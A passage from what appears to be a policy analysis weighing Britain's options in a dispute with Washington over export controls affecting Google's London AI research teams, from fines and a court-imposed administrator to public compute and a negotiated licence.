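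Britain could fine Google for obeying Washington. But a company that faces a fine in one country and prison sentences for its managers in another will normally pay the fine.

Given a year, ministers might consider copying the 1965 Fruehauf case, in which French directors asked a court for an administrator and the resulting loss of control excused the American parent. No one at the English company is likely to ask a court for one, because Alphabet can replace its board. Parliament would have to impose an administrator by statute, and the administrator would take over an office with no training cluster. Google LLC would also have one more reason to share nothing, since the laboratory would have become a British-run organisation asking for controlled American technology.

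Ministers could instead find the researchers other computers. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. If it did nothing else, it would need three to nine months to perform as much computation as Google used for Gemini Ultra in 2023, depending on how efficiently the software ran. A British team working without Google's code could therefore have a respectable model after a year, though it would probably be well behind Gemini. The team would need American chips to go further.

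A negotiated licence looks more promising, and the 1982 settlement is a fair model for it. Shultz found something the Europeans could agree to without admitting that the embargo was right, and Reagan used that agreement to withdraw it. Britain could offer tighter security at King's Cross, including background checks on staff, a ban on copying weights, and American inspectors on site, and perhaps a concession on the digital services tax. The Commerce Department could then license the London teams and say that it had made Gemini safer.

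Google would want the same licence, and might have a better chance of getting it than the British government. In June, Anthropic's promises about security seem to have done more to restore access than British lobbying did. Google also supplies Gemini to the American military for classified work, so the Pentagon would have its own reason to care if losing the London teams slowed the model's development.
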